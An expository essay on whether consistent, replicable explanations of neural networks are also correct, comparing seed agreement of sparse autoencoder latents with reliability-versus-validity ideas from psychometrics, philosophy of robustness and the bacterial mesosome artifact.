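# Stable but wrong explanations of neural networks: when consistency is evidence and when it is not

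## What an explanation of a network claims, and what makes it right

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers specify how it learns from examples, but not what it learns. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that together make the network work, but it produces no description of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to supply that description. They report, for example, that one part of a network detects edges, or that another tracks whether a quotation is still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces such efforts back to the 1980s and earlier.

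Researchers can rarely check an explanation against a ground truth, meaning an answer they know to be correct because they built the network or the data themselves. Instead, they can check whether a finding recurs. If the same part of a network seems to detect edges in a thousand new images, or if a second network trained from scratch turns out to have such a part too, they tend to believe the finding more. An explanation that recurs in this way is stable, but it can still be wrong every time. How serious that worry is depends on what the explanation claims.

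### Units and interventions

For every input, each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers, called the layer's activation. Language models, which predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), produce such a vector for each token at each layer. Each entry of the vector is a neuron. Researchers at first labelled neurons one by one. Some neurons seem to track a single concept, but many respond strongly to several unrelated ones. Much recent work therefore studies directions, which are fixed weightings of all the neurons in a layer. Researchers use the extent of an activation along a direction to measure how strongly a concept is present. Barez and colleagues note that treating concepts as directions works well for some concepts and badly for others.

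A saliency map is a heat map over an input, usually an image. In the basic version, the researcher computes, for each pixel, how much the output score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. The map shows which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not how the network uses them to produce the output.

A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict a property such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer.

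A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $a(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, in which almost every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}a + b_{dec}$ (notation from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). Each entry of $a$, together with its column of $W_{dec}$, is a latent (much of the literature calls it a feature). Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

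A circuit is a larger object, a subset of a network's components and connections that jointly produce some behaviour. The textbook example is a pair of attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, that let a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the two heads make "B" more likely to come next. Neurons, directions, latents, highlighted regions and circuits are all interpretive units, the things that explanations name.

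Observing activations shows only correlations. To find out what a unit does, researchers intervene by changing its activation in the middle of a run and watching the output. Ablation deletes the unit, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces the activation with the one the unit had on another input. Steering adds to the activation, so the rest of the network runs as if the unit were more active than it was.

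### Three claims under one label

A researcher who labels a latent "primary" could be making any of three claims. The response claim is that the latent is active when the word "primary" is in the input. The information claim is that someone who knew only the latent's value could tell whether the word is there. The use claim is that later layers use the latent, in a way that fits the label, when they produce the output. A latent that is active on every "primary" and also on half of all other words would support the response claim but give very little information about whether the word is there.

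The label describes a real latent, which Arad and colleagues examined in layer 8 of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The latent is most active on "primary" in its various spellings. They increased its activation while the model continued the words "She saw a". A small increase changed nothing, a medium one produced a sentence about a teacher, and a large one produced a string made up mostly of the word "school". The response claim was therefore true, but it would be a mistake to read the label as meaning that the latent makes the model write "primary". The output reads as if the preceding word had been "primary", after which "school" is a likely next word. The latent's function is to mark the word just read.

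Two scores measure this mismatch, both using the twenty vocabulary tokens most aligned with the latent's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that appear on that list, and for the "primary" latent it was 0.82. The output score is how much strongly increasing the latent's activation raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral words "In my experience,", and it was 0.000005. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Among 6,800 latents that Arad and colleagues drew at random from two Gemma models, few scored high on both. Latents in the first half of a network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. A latent with a near-zero output score can still affect what the model writes, because the score covers only the listed tokens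 and would miss a rise in the probability of "school" caused by the "primary" latent.

Activations may also contain information that the network doesn't use, such as leftovers from earlier processing, and a probe will still find it. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), cite earlier findings that probes recover linguistic properties the model's task never required. They test whether a model uses information by removing it and measuring the effect. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), describes four steps for applying this test to syntax. First, the researcher checks that the model contains syntactic information. Second, removing that information must make the model worse at predicting the next word. Third, performance must drop more than it does when an equal amount of random information is removed, because almost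 any damage to an activation does some harm. Finally, restoring the syntactic information should bring performance close to its original level.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a requirement from the philosophy of cognitive science. If BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might explain the mistake by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This is an explanation only if some pattern of activations carries information about parts of speech, the model uses that pattern, and the pattern can be wrong about a particular word. Harding calls the last condition misrepresentation and offers all three as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Misrepresentation matters in practice because researchers often look inside a network to explain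 its errors.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers with heat maps over the words of a text. The maps highlight random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using these maps would make better decisions because the right answers come with sensible-looking maps, but the maps would have no connection to the words the model relied on.

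Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because every explanation is an approximation, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead. The label of the "primary" latent is faithful to what the latent responds to but not to what it makes the model write. This suggests that we need to specify which claim we are testing before we judge a label.

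### What stays the same, and under what change

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Researchers test stability by varying several different things, and they do not always distinguish them.

They may change the input. They may alter a single input slightly and check that its heat map stays the same, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) call robustness in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* Or they may draw a fresh sample of inputs and check that a neuron keeps its label, which is what Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) mean by stability in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*.

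Researchers may change the seed of the explaining method, which is the number that fixes the random choices in training. Two seeds give two independent runs, so an SAE trained twice on the same activations may yield two different dictionaries. Measuring how well they agree is a separate problem. The network under study is the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the method.

Researchers may instead retrain the explained network with a different seed and look for the same neuron, direction or circuit in the new network.

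With language models they can also reword the prompt. Barez and colleagues propose a measure for this. Let $s(x')$ be the effect of an intervention on the unit, that is, the model's performance before the intervention minus its performance after, for a paraphrase $x'$ of the prompt $x$. Consistency is then the average over prompts of

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[s(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[s(x')^2]}$$

where the variance and the mean run over the paraphrases of one prompt. The value is 1 when the intervention has the same effect under every wording. It depends on the unit and the intervention and not at all on the label, so a unit with a mistaken label can score 1.

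Different models may rightly get different explanations, even when their outputs match. For example, two programs might add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one by looping through them and the other by computing $n(n+1)/2$. They agree on every input, but a correct account of how one works would be false of the other. Yet some tests of explanation methods assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out this premise and the rule that follows from it, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. They present the premise as something the literature relies on and leave its merits open, but the adding programs are a counterexample to it. As Subhash and colleagues observe, an explanation's stability under changes of input also depends partly on the network's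 own function, and where the output changes sharply, a good explanation may have to change too. Some methods, however, give explanations that change faster than the function does.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when measuring things like anxiety, for which there is no true reading to compare with. They came to distinguish reliability, getting the same reading each time, from validity, getting the right one. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models that grade text, links each property to a type of error. Random errors scatter the readings and reduce reliability. Systematic errors push every reading the same way and reduce validity, and repeating the measurement does not reveal them. In interpretability, the corresponding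 danger is the stable artifact, a recurring finding produced by the method, the data or the observer rather than by the mechanism it is said to describe.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what counts as evidence when no accepted criterion exists. They argue that whether a high retest correlation counts for or against a test depends on the theory of the trait. A test of passing moods that returned the same score for a year would be a bad test. They also warn that high internal consistency can lower validity. They consider a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than a plain retest. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test but does not improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning, however steady the scores were beforehand. Ablation and steering provide this kind of evidence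 about networks.

Reliability and validity differ by degree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements of it by methods as different as possible. One of its examples is a 1937 study of animal drives. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each wheel measure correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in an obstruction box, a very different apparatus. The wheel's readings were very repeatable, but a large part of what they measured was specific to the wheel. On the same scale, comparing an SAE with a second one trained from a new seed is close to a pure test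 of reliability, while testing the SAE's labels with an intervention is a good deal closer to a test of validity.

### Stability as a score

Evaluations of explanations now routinely treat stability as a separate quality. Subhash and colleagues sorted the mathematical definitions they found into four main families, with robustness in one and faithfulness in another. They also found that the same property may be called robustness in one paper, stability in another, and even fidelity, the usual synonym for faithfulness, in a third. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 sources and condensed their metrics into 41 groups that serve seven aims. Two of these aims, continuity and consistency, concern stability. Continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations, and consistency means that repeated evaluations give the same explanation. Fidelity and plausibility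 are separate aims. Fidelity gets the most attention, with eighteen groups aimed directly at it, compared with two for consistency.

Research on the internals of networks makes the same distinction. Yan and colleagues treat the faithfulness and the stability of neuron labels as separate problems and derive guarantees for each. Barez and colleagues judge a finding on five dimensions: stability, attribution faithfulness, completeness, causal validity and human interpretability. They hold that no single dimension is enough.

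The separation is easier to lose when a paper offers a reliability score to people who must decide whether to trust an explanation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls reliability a core requirement, beyond plausibility, and proposes a family of indices for it that users can merge into a single number. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) starts from models that make the same predictions and yet get different feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature mattered. For an input $x$ and $k$ such models, its Explanation Reliability Score is

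$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\varphi_{M_i}(x), \varphi_{M_j}(x)\big)$$

where $\varphi_{M_i}(x)$ is the attribution for model $M_i$ and $\rho$ measures how well two attributions agree. The score is simply the average agreement over all pairs. Below 0.5, the paper advises, nobody should report a single model's explanation as the official reason for a decision. That is sensible advice, and the paper is frank that the score is a heuristic without formal guarantees. Its validation computes the score from four models and then looks at a fifth. Where the score was above 0.7, the fifth model's explanation agreed with the others 89.2% of the time, and where it was below 0.5, 34.1% of the time. A high score therefore predicts that one more model will get the same explanation, which is reliability in the psychologists' sense, and the validation never compares any of the five explanations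 with what its model computes.

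## When agreement is evidence and when it is not

A score that predicts the result of one more run is useful, but people who repeat an analysis usually also take agreement as a sign that the explanation is right. Scientists in many fields do the same. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) observe in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* that journal reviewers often hold a paper back until its authors have reached the same result by a second method.

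The reasoning is that repetitions would disagree if a finding were an error, and since they agree, the finding is probably not an error.

This reasoning has worked well. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin used thirteen methods to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, and the results agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon took the existence of atoms to be the common cause of all thirteen results.

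Once someone has decided how similar two findings must be to count as the same, checking whether repetitions agree is mostly counting. The claim that errors would disagree needs more scrutiny. It holds if the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one repetition doesn't make the same error more likely in the next. Ten people who add up a column of figures will rarely make the same error, so their agreement is good evidence that the total is right. But if the column contains a misprint, all ten will agree on a wrong total.

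When repetitions agree far more than chance would predict, something they share explains the agreement, but it may not be the truth of the finding. Almost every organism studied uses the same genetic code, the table that matches triplets of bases in RNA to amino acids. So many other tables were possible that coincidence is not a serious explanation. The accepted explanation is that the code arose once and later organisms inherited it. Finding the same code in a thousand species therefore doesn't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence that it is the best one.

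### Five runs that agree

An invented example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a researcher trains an explaining method such as an SAE, finds a unit, and then retrains the method from new seeds to see whether the unit comes back. Call the unit right if the network really uses it in the way the researcher describes. A right unit reappears in each new run with probability 0.9, and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If errors are independent between runs, a right unit reappears five times out of five with probability $0.9^5$, about 0.59. For a wrong unit the figure is $0.2^5$, about 0.0003. Five agreeing runs therefore favour "right" by

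$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^5 \approx 1{,}845 \text{ to } 1.$$

Now suppose that 30% of wrong units come from a bias that every run shares. Perhaps the training data contain some regularity that the method always turns into a unit, whether or not the network uses it. These units reappear with probability 0.9, just as right ones do. If $b$ is the share of wrong units that come from the bias, then $n$ agreeing runs favour "right" by

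$$\frac{0.9^n}{b \cdot 0.9^n + (1-b)\cdot 0.2^n}.$$

With $b = 0.3$ and five runs, the ratio is about 3.3 to 1, and more runs barely raise it. As $n$ grows, $0.2^n$ shrinks much faster than $0.9^n$, so the ratio approaches $1/b$ (here $1/0.3$, or 3.33) but never exceeds it. The percentages in the table are the probability that the unit is right, for a researcher who began with even odds.

| Agreeing runs | Independent errors | 30% of wrong units from a shared bias |
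|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 (82%) | 2.2 to 1 (69%) |
| 2 | 20 to 1 (95%) | 3.0 to 1 (75%) |
| 3 | 91 to 1 (99%) | 3.25 to 1 (76%) |
| 5 | 1,845 to 1 (99.9%) | 3.33 to 1 (77%) |
| 10 | 3.4 million to 1 (over 99.9%) | 3.33 to 1 (77%) |

The first two or three runs are useful because they eliminate wrong units that appeared by chance. After five runs, about 99.9% of the wrong units that remain are products of the bias. The researcher can't see this in the results, because a unit that appeared in all five runs has the same record whatever $b$ is.

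Even if a bias accounts for only one wrong unit in a hundred, five agreeing runs favor a unit being right by about 95 to 1 instead of 1,845 to 1. Biased units can also reappear more often than right ones. Suppose they reappear every time, while right ones still reappear nine times in ten. With $b = 0.3$, the ratio peaks at about 2.5 after two agreeing runs and then falls. By the twelfth run it is below 1, so reappearing in every run is slight evidence against the unit.

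The figure of 1,845 also depends on how strict the standard is for calling two units the same. A looser standard lets more wrong units through. If they reappear with probability 0.6, agreement across five runs with independent errors multiplies the odds that a unit is right by only 7.6. The starting odds matter too. If only one candidate unit in 2,000 is right, even multiplying the odds by 1,845 leaves a unit with slightly less than an even chance of being right.

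### Models that share their assumptions

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the argument from agreement its best-known general form in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. He compares two ways of supporting a conclusion. A chain of $m$ steps, each with probability $p_0$ of error, succeeds only if every step does, which has probability $(1-p_0)^m$. If there are instead $m$ independent derivations of the conclusion, each with probability $p_0$ of error, the support is lost only if all of them fail, which has probability $p_0^m$. A ten-step argument with a 5% chance of error at each step goes wrong about 40% of the time. Three independent arguments, each with that 40% chance of error, all go wrong only about 6% of the time.

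This calculation multiplies the probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Wimsatt acknowledges this and warns that wrongly assuming independence produces an illusion of robustness that good investigators can fail to notice for a long time.

His main case is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because groups that have it do better than other groups. Most leading theorists doubted that it mattered much, and nearly all the mathematical models supported them. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm opposing individual selection. He examined twelve published models to see why they had not shown this. He found five common assumptions, all biologically unrealistic, each of which independently weakened group selection. Every model included at least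 three of these assumptions, and five models included them all. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection.

Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so their wishes do not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification, especially thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. The twelve models' errors were not independent, even though the models came from a variety of biologists.

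Methods can also agree because they respond to nothing. Wimsatt reads one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, that measures of different traits should come apart, as a guard against this. The danger is easy to see in a stability score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* defines its reliability index for an input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in the explanation under small variations of the input, the model or the data. An explainer that gave every input the same scores, whatever the network did, would have a $\Delta$ of zero and so receive the top mark of 1. The paper offers the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness and correctness, and this example shows why it could not replace them.

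*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) raised a more basic objection to the idea, which Wimsatt took from the population biologist Richard Levins. Levins had advised biologists to build several models of the same phenomenon, with a common biological assumption but different simplifications, and to trust what all the models implied. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober reply, in a passage that Schupbach quotes in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, that the common assumption guarantees that the models are not independent. If that assumption is false and produces the shared result, the models will agree on something false.

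Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes another part of their argument. A theorist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true. But Levins intended the method for fields in which every model is an idealization and therefore strictly false.

Weisberg responds by being more careful about what the agreement supports. His example is a set of models of predators and their prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls, leaving more prey per predator. Adding a limit on the prey population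 removes much of the original model's behaviour, including its endless regular cycles, but the pesticide still has this effect, as it does after further changes to the model.

Weisberg concludes that the models support a conditional claim that, other things being equal, if two populations depend on each other in the way the models have in common, a general pesticide will help the prey. Whether any actual pair of species meets this condition is a separate question, most reliably answered by observing them. Agreement among SAEs can be read the same way. The SAEs all assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Their agreement supports the claim that, if this assumption is right, a particular direction belongs in the dictionary, but it gives much weaker support to the assumption itself.

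Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement between models can confirm anything. In a 2025 paper, McLoone, Orzack and Sober develop an existing objection that a perfectly logical reasoner would learn nothing from the fact that a model implies a result, because that fact is a truth of logic. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real scientists are not perfectly logical. They can learn from a derivation that an assumption they thought necessary can be dropped, and this can reasonably make them more confident that the remaining assumptions matter. He grants that this is not yet empirical confirmation.

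Experiments differ from derivations because each result is itself empirical evidence. Retraining an SAE is more like an experiment, since nobody knows beforehand whether a latent will return. The complaint about truths of logic therefore does not apply to it, but the complaint about shared assumptions still does. In the invented example, the ceiling of $1/b$ shows how large the problem of shared assumptions is.

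### What a repetition could rule out

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong requirement. His main example comes from the history of Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains from a single plant. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he tried pollen of other shapes, and it moved too. That left open whether a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter caused the motion. Brown then tested powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. About eighty years after Brown's first observation, Einstein explained the motion by the agitation of the liquid's molecules.

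Many of these experiments were almost identical. If something about Brown's way of suspending particles had caused the motion, both pollen in water and powdered rock in water would have misled him. The experiments' errors were therefore far from independent, yet scientists rightly found the series convincing. Schupbach argues that this was because each new experiment could have ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out. On his account, a repetition counts as evidence if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again and some surviving rival leads us to expect a different one.

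He also works out how much such a repetition is worth. Let $H$ be the favoured explanation, $H'$ a rival that excludes it, and $E$ the results so far. When a new result eliminates $H'$, the benefit to $H$ depends on

$$\Pr(H') \times \Pr(E \mid H'),$$

the rival's initial plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted the earlier results. Eliminating a far-fetched rival adds little. Eliminating a plausible one that had fitted everything so far adds a lot.

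This explains why the ratio in the invented example stops rising. The researcher starts at even odds, with a 50% probability that the unit is right, 35% that it is a random error and 15% that it is a product of the shared bias. Five agreeing runs cut the probability of random error to 0.03% but raise the probability of shared bias to 23%. A sixth run cannot help, because a biased unit is just as likely to reappear as a right one. Only a test that a biased unit would probably fail can raise the ratio past this limit.

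On this account, the value of repeating an interpretability experiment depends on what the repetition changes. Retraining an SAE with a new seed can rule out the possibility that a latent is an accident of the random starting point. But the training data and the SAE's design stay the same, so the latent could still be one that they would produce from any starting point.

Schupbach's mathematics assumes that the new result is almost certain to appear if the favoured explanation is true. Lehtinen points out that this is realistic only if the change is so small that everyone already expects it to make no difference, and then we learn little from repeating the result. The objection weakens the equations more than the basic idea, because a test can favour one explanation over another even if neither makes the result certain. In the example, a right unit reappears only nine times in ten, but the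 early runs are still informative.

A harder problem is that researchers can test only the rival explanations they have thought of. Schupbach's equations include a term for all the unlisted explanations, and this term shrinks only if the new result is also unlikely under them.

### The bacterial mesosome

For more than twenty years, from about 1960, microbiologists believed that some bacteria contained a bag-shaped membrane structure called the mesosome. Only electron microscopes could show it, and because these need a vacuum, biologists had to prepare the cells heavily first. They fixed the cells with chemicals, mostly osmium tetroxide, and used substances such as glycol to protect them from freezing water. Some then embedded the cells in resin and cut them into very thin slices, while others froze them quickly and fractured them along their membranes.

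At first mesosomes appeared under a variety of conditions, but later more and more preparations failed to show them. Opinion about them also changed, as the titles of papers cited in Hudson's *Mesosomes* (1999) show. A 1975 review was titled "Mesosomes: Membranous Bacterial Organelles", a 1976 paper had "Real Structures or Artifacts?" in its title, and the title of a 1981 paper described them as "Method Dependent Artifacts". Experiments showed that the chemical fixatives directly damaged membranes, and by the mid-1980s biologists had concluded that sample preparation produced the mesosomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to show that perfectly replicable data can still be unreliable.

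Philosophers and historians disagree about whether the argument from agreement misled the biologists or helped correct them. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it failed, and *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarizes his case. In his account, microscopists spent fifteen years taking images from various preparation techniques as evidence for the mesosome, then decided that those techniques had created it. Rasmussen denies that they used robustness to choose between conflicting observations. He also sees the episode as an example of what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, the circular reasoning in which scientists trust results because the instrument is good and judge the instrument good because it gives the right results.

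Culp defends robustness. In her view, biologists accepted the mesosome while diverse evidence supported it, and gave it up when the evidence against it became more diverse. In later work she argues that agreement between independent methods is also the way out of Collins's circle. Her example is DNA sequencing, where techniques that rely on different biochemical processes and theoretical assumptions often give the same sequence.

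Hudson rejects Culp's account of the mesosome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that biologists reasoning from robustness would never have believed in mesosomes. He thinks the biologists actually used what he calls reliable process reasoning, trusting an image to the extent that they had reason to think the process behind it gave a faithful picture. They first judged the preparation of samples to be reliable, then found by experiment that it was not. The philosopher Marcel Weber similarly sees the refutation of mesosomes as an ordinary demonstration that the fixative caused their appearance.

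Culp's account needs a way to tell which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust, and nobody has supplied a measure. Counting the techniques that agree would not work, because any number of techniques that damage membranes can agree. Hudson and Weber better explain what settled the question. But the decisive experiments did vary the preparation, as Culp would recommend, and Schupbach's account explains why that variation mattered more than others. Real mesosomes should have appeared however gently biologists treated the cells, whereas mesosomes made by fixatives should have disappeared when biologists stopped using fixatives. Agreement among samples that had all gone through damaging preparation could not distinguish these possibilities.

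Biologists also had evidence from attempts to isolate cell structures, which the debate has largely neglected. They can break cells open and recover nuclei and mitochondria more or less intact, usually with a centrifuge, but nobody ever isolated a mesosome. Once they have isolated a structure, they may also be able to measure enzyme activity that fits its supposed function.

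## Features that reappear across training runs

Researchers who study SAEs can repeat their preparation much more easily than the microbiologists could, by training a second SAE from a new seed and checking whether it contains the first one's latents.

In early tests with small dictionaries on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, more than 90% of latents had a close match in a second run. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried larger dictionaries and a newer type of SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, using the same data in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and only 30% of these appeared in both.

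The overlap is too small to call SAE dictionaries as a whole stable, but one could still argue that the latents that recur across runs with different seeds are the most likely to be real.

### Matching one dictionary to another

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 5 of one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 of another. To find partners, researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity,

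$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then gives every latent exactly one partner, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

Each latent has two directions, a row of the encoder that triggers it and a column of the decoder that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched encoders and decoders separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Random directions would not match that closely. Activations in Pythia-160M, a small model, have 768 dimensions, and in a space of that size the best match for a given direction among 32,000 random ones usually has a cosine below 0.2.

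Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on Pythia-160M and found that the two shared 42% of their latents. When they trained nine, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. The overlap fell as SAEs got larger and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

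Reappearance distinguishes one latent from another only because some latents fail to reappear. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label each latent, then had a model use the label to pick out the texts on which the latent was active. On average, labels worked better for latents that appeared in more of the nine SAEs. But a second run can miss a pattern that is plainly there. The label for one latent, abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, yet the latent's partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label.

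Paulo and Belrose also came across a case in which the runs were not independent. Other researchers had successfully matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The SAEs came from a public collection, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE in it from the same seed. Some of the agreement between layers may therefore come from the shared starting weights.

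### When two runs have to agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about seed agreement and propose a score for it. For two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with columns $a_i$ and $b_j$, the mean correlation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary and $M$ ranges over all ways of pairing $n$ columns of one with $n$ columns of the other. It is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching. If $A$ and $B$ come from two training runs, Song and colleagues call the result PW-MCC, for "pairwise". If $B$ is the true dictionary, which is available only when the experimenter made the data, they call it GT-MCC, for "ground truth". PW-MCC measures reliability and GT-MCC measures validity, and researchers who work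 on real networks can compute only the first.

Under some conditions, SAEs that agree across training runs must also be correct. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a true dictionary $A$, so that $x = Af$ for a list $f$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different lists with at most $k$ nonzero entries give the same activation. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from sparse coding which shows that, if the data are varied enough, any two dictionaries that satisfy this condition and rebuild the data perfectly with $k$ directions at a time are identical except for the order and scale of their columns. The true dictionary rebuilds the data perfectly, so any SAE that meets the conditions must have found it.

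Real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Their reconstructions always contain some error. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only for a particular set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active. For 16 latents with 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, a typical size in research, the number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem would not explain why.

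Song and colleagues therefore tested the idea on artificial data. They drew 16 random directions in a space of 8 dimensions and built 50,000 data points, each from 3 of the directions. They trained two types of SAE from five seeds. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of its list and sets the rest to zero. A standard SAE is trained with a penalty on total activity, so its number of active latents can vary. The TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of about 0.97, and their PW-MCC rose with it during training to about the same value. The standard SAEs reached only 0.63. That may be no better than chance, because in 8 dimensions the closest of 16 random directions to any given one has an average cosine of almost 0.7 with it, and the one-to-one rule lowers that average.

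The two scores diverged when the SAE was the wrong size. With 80 true directions and 160 latents, GT-MCC was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. An SAE with extra latents can represent one true direction in several equally good ways, and different runs learn different ones. The gap also comes partly from the formulas, because GT-MCC scores only the 80 latents that best match the truth, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. If 80 latents matched between runs at 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, the average would be 0.77. Researchers who had only PW-MCC would have underrated a dictionary that contained nearly every true direction. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, both scores were low, at 0.75 and 0.60.

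In these tests, agreement between runs never exceeded agreement with the truth by much, and with the wrong size it was much lower than agreement with the truth. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Beyond SAEs*, using 16 artificial datasets built from dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 directions. Some datasets used all directions equally often, while others used a few very often and most rarely. On each dataset they trained seven methods, including their own, from three seeds. Many of the SAEs failed to recover the true directions. On the largest dictionary, even with all directions equally common, TopK SAEs had an average similarity to the truth of 0.18, close to what random directions would get. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between similarity across runs and similarity to the truth was 0.90 for the latents' directions and 0.99 for their activity.

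This is the best direct evidence that seed agreement tracks real features. The SAEs' errors differed from run to run, as independent errors should. Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not establish recovery, and the test's design gives one reason. All the data were sums of a few directions, exactly as an SAE assumes, so none of the 16 datasets could reveal a bias that arises when real activations violate that assumption. Song and colleagues also gave the TopK SAEs the correct $k$ in their main tests, so those tests could not show the errors caused by a wrong $k$, which every run can repeat.

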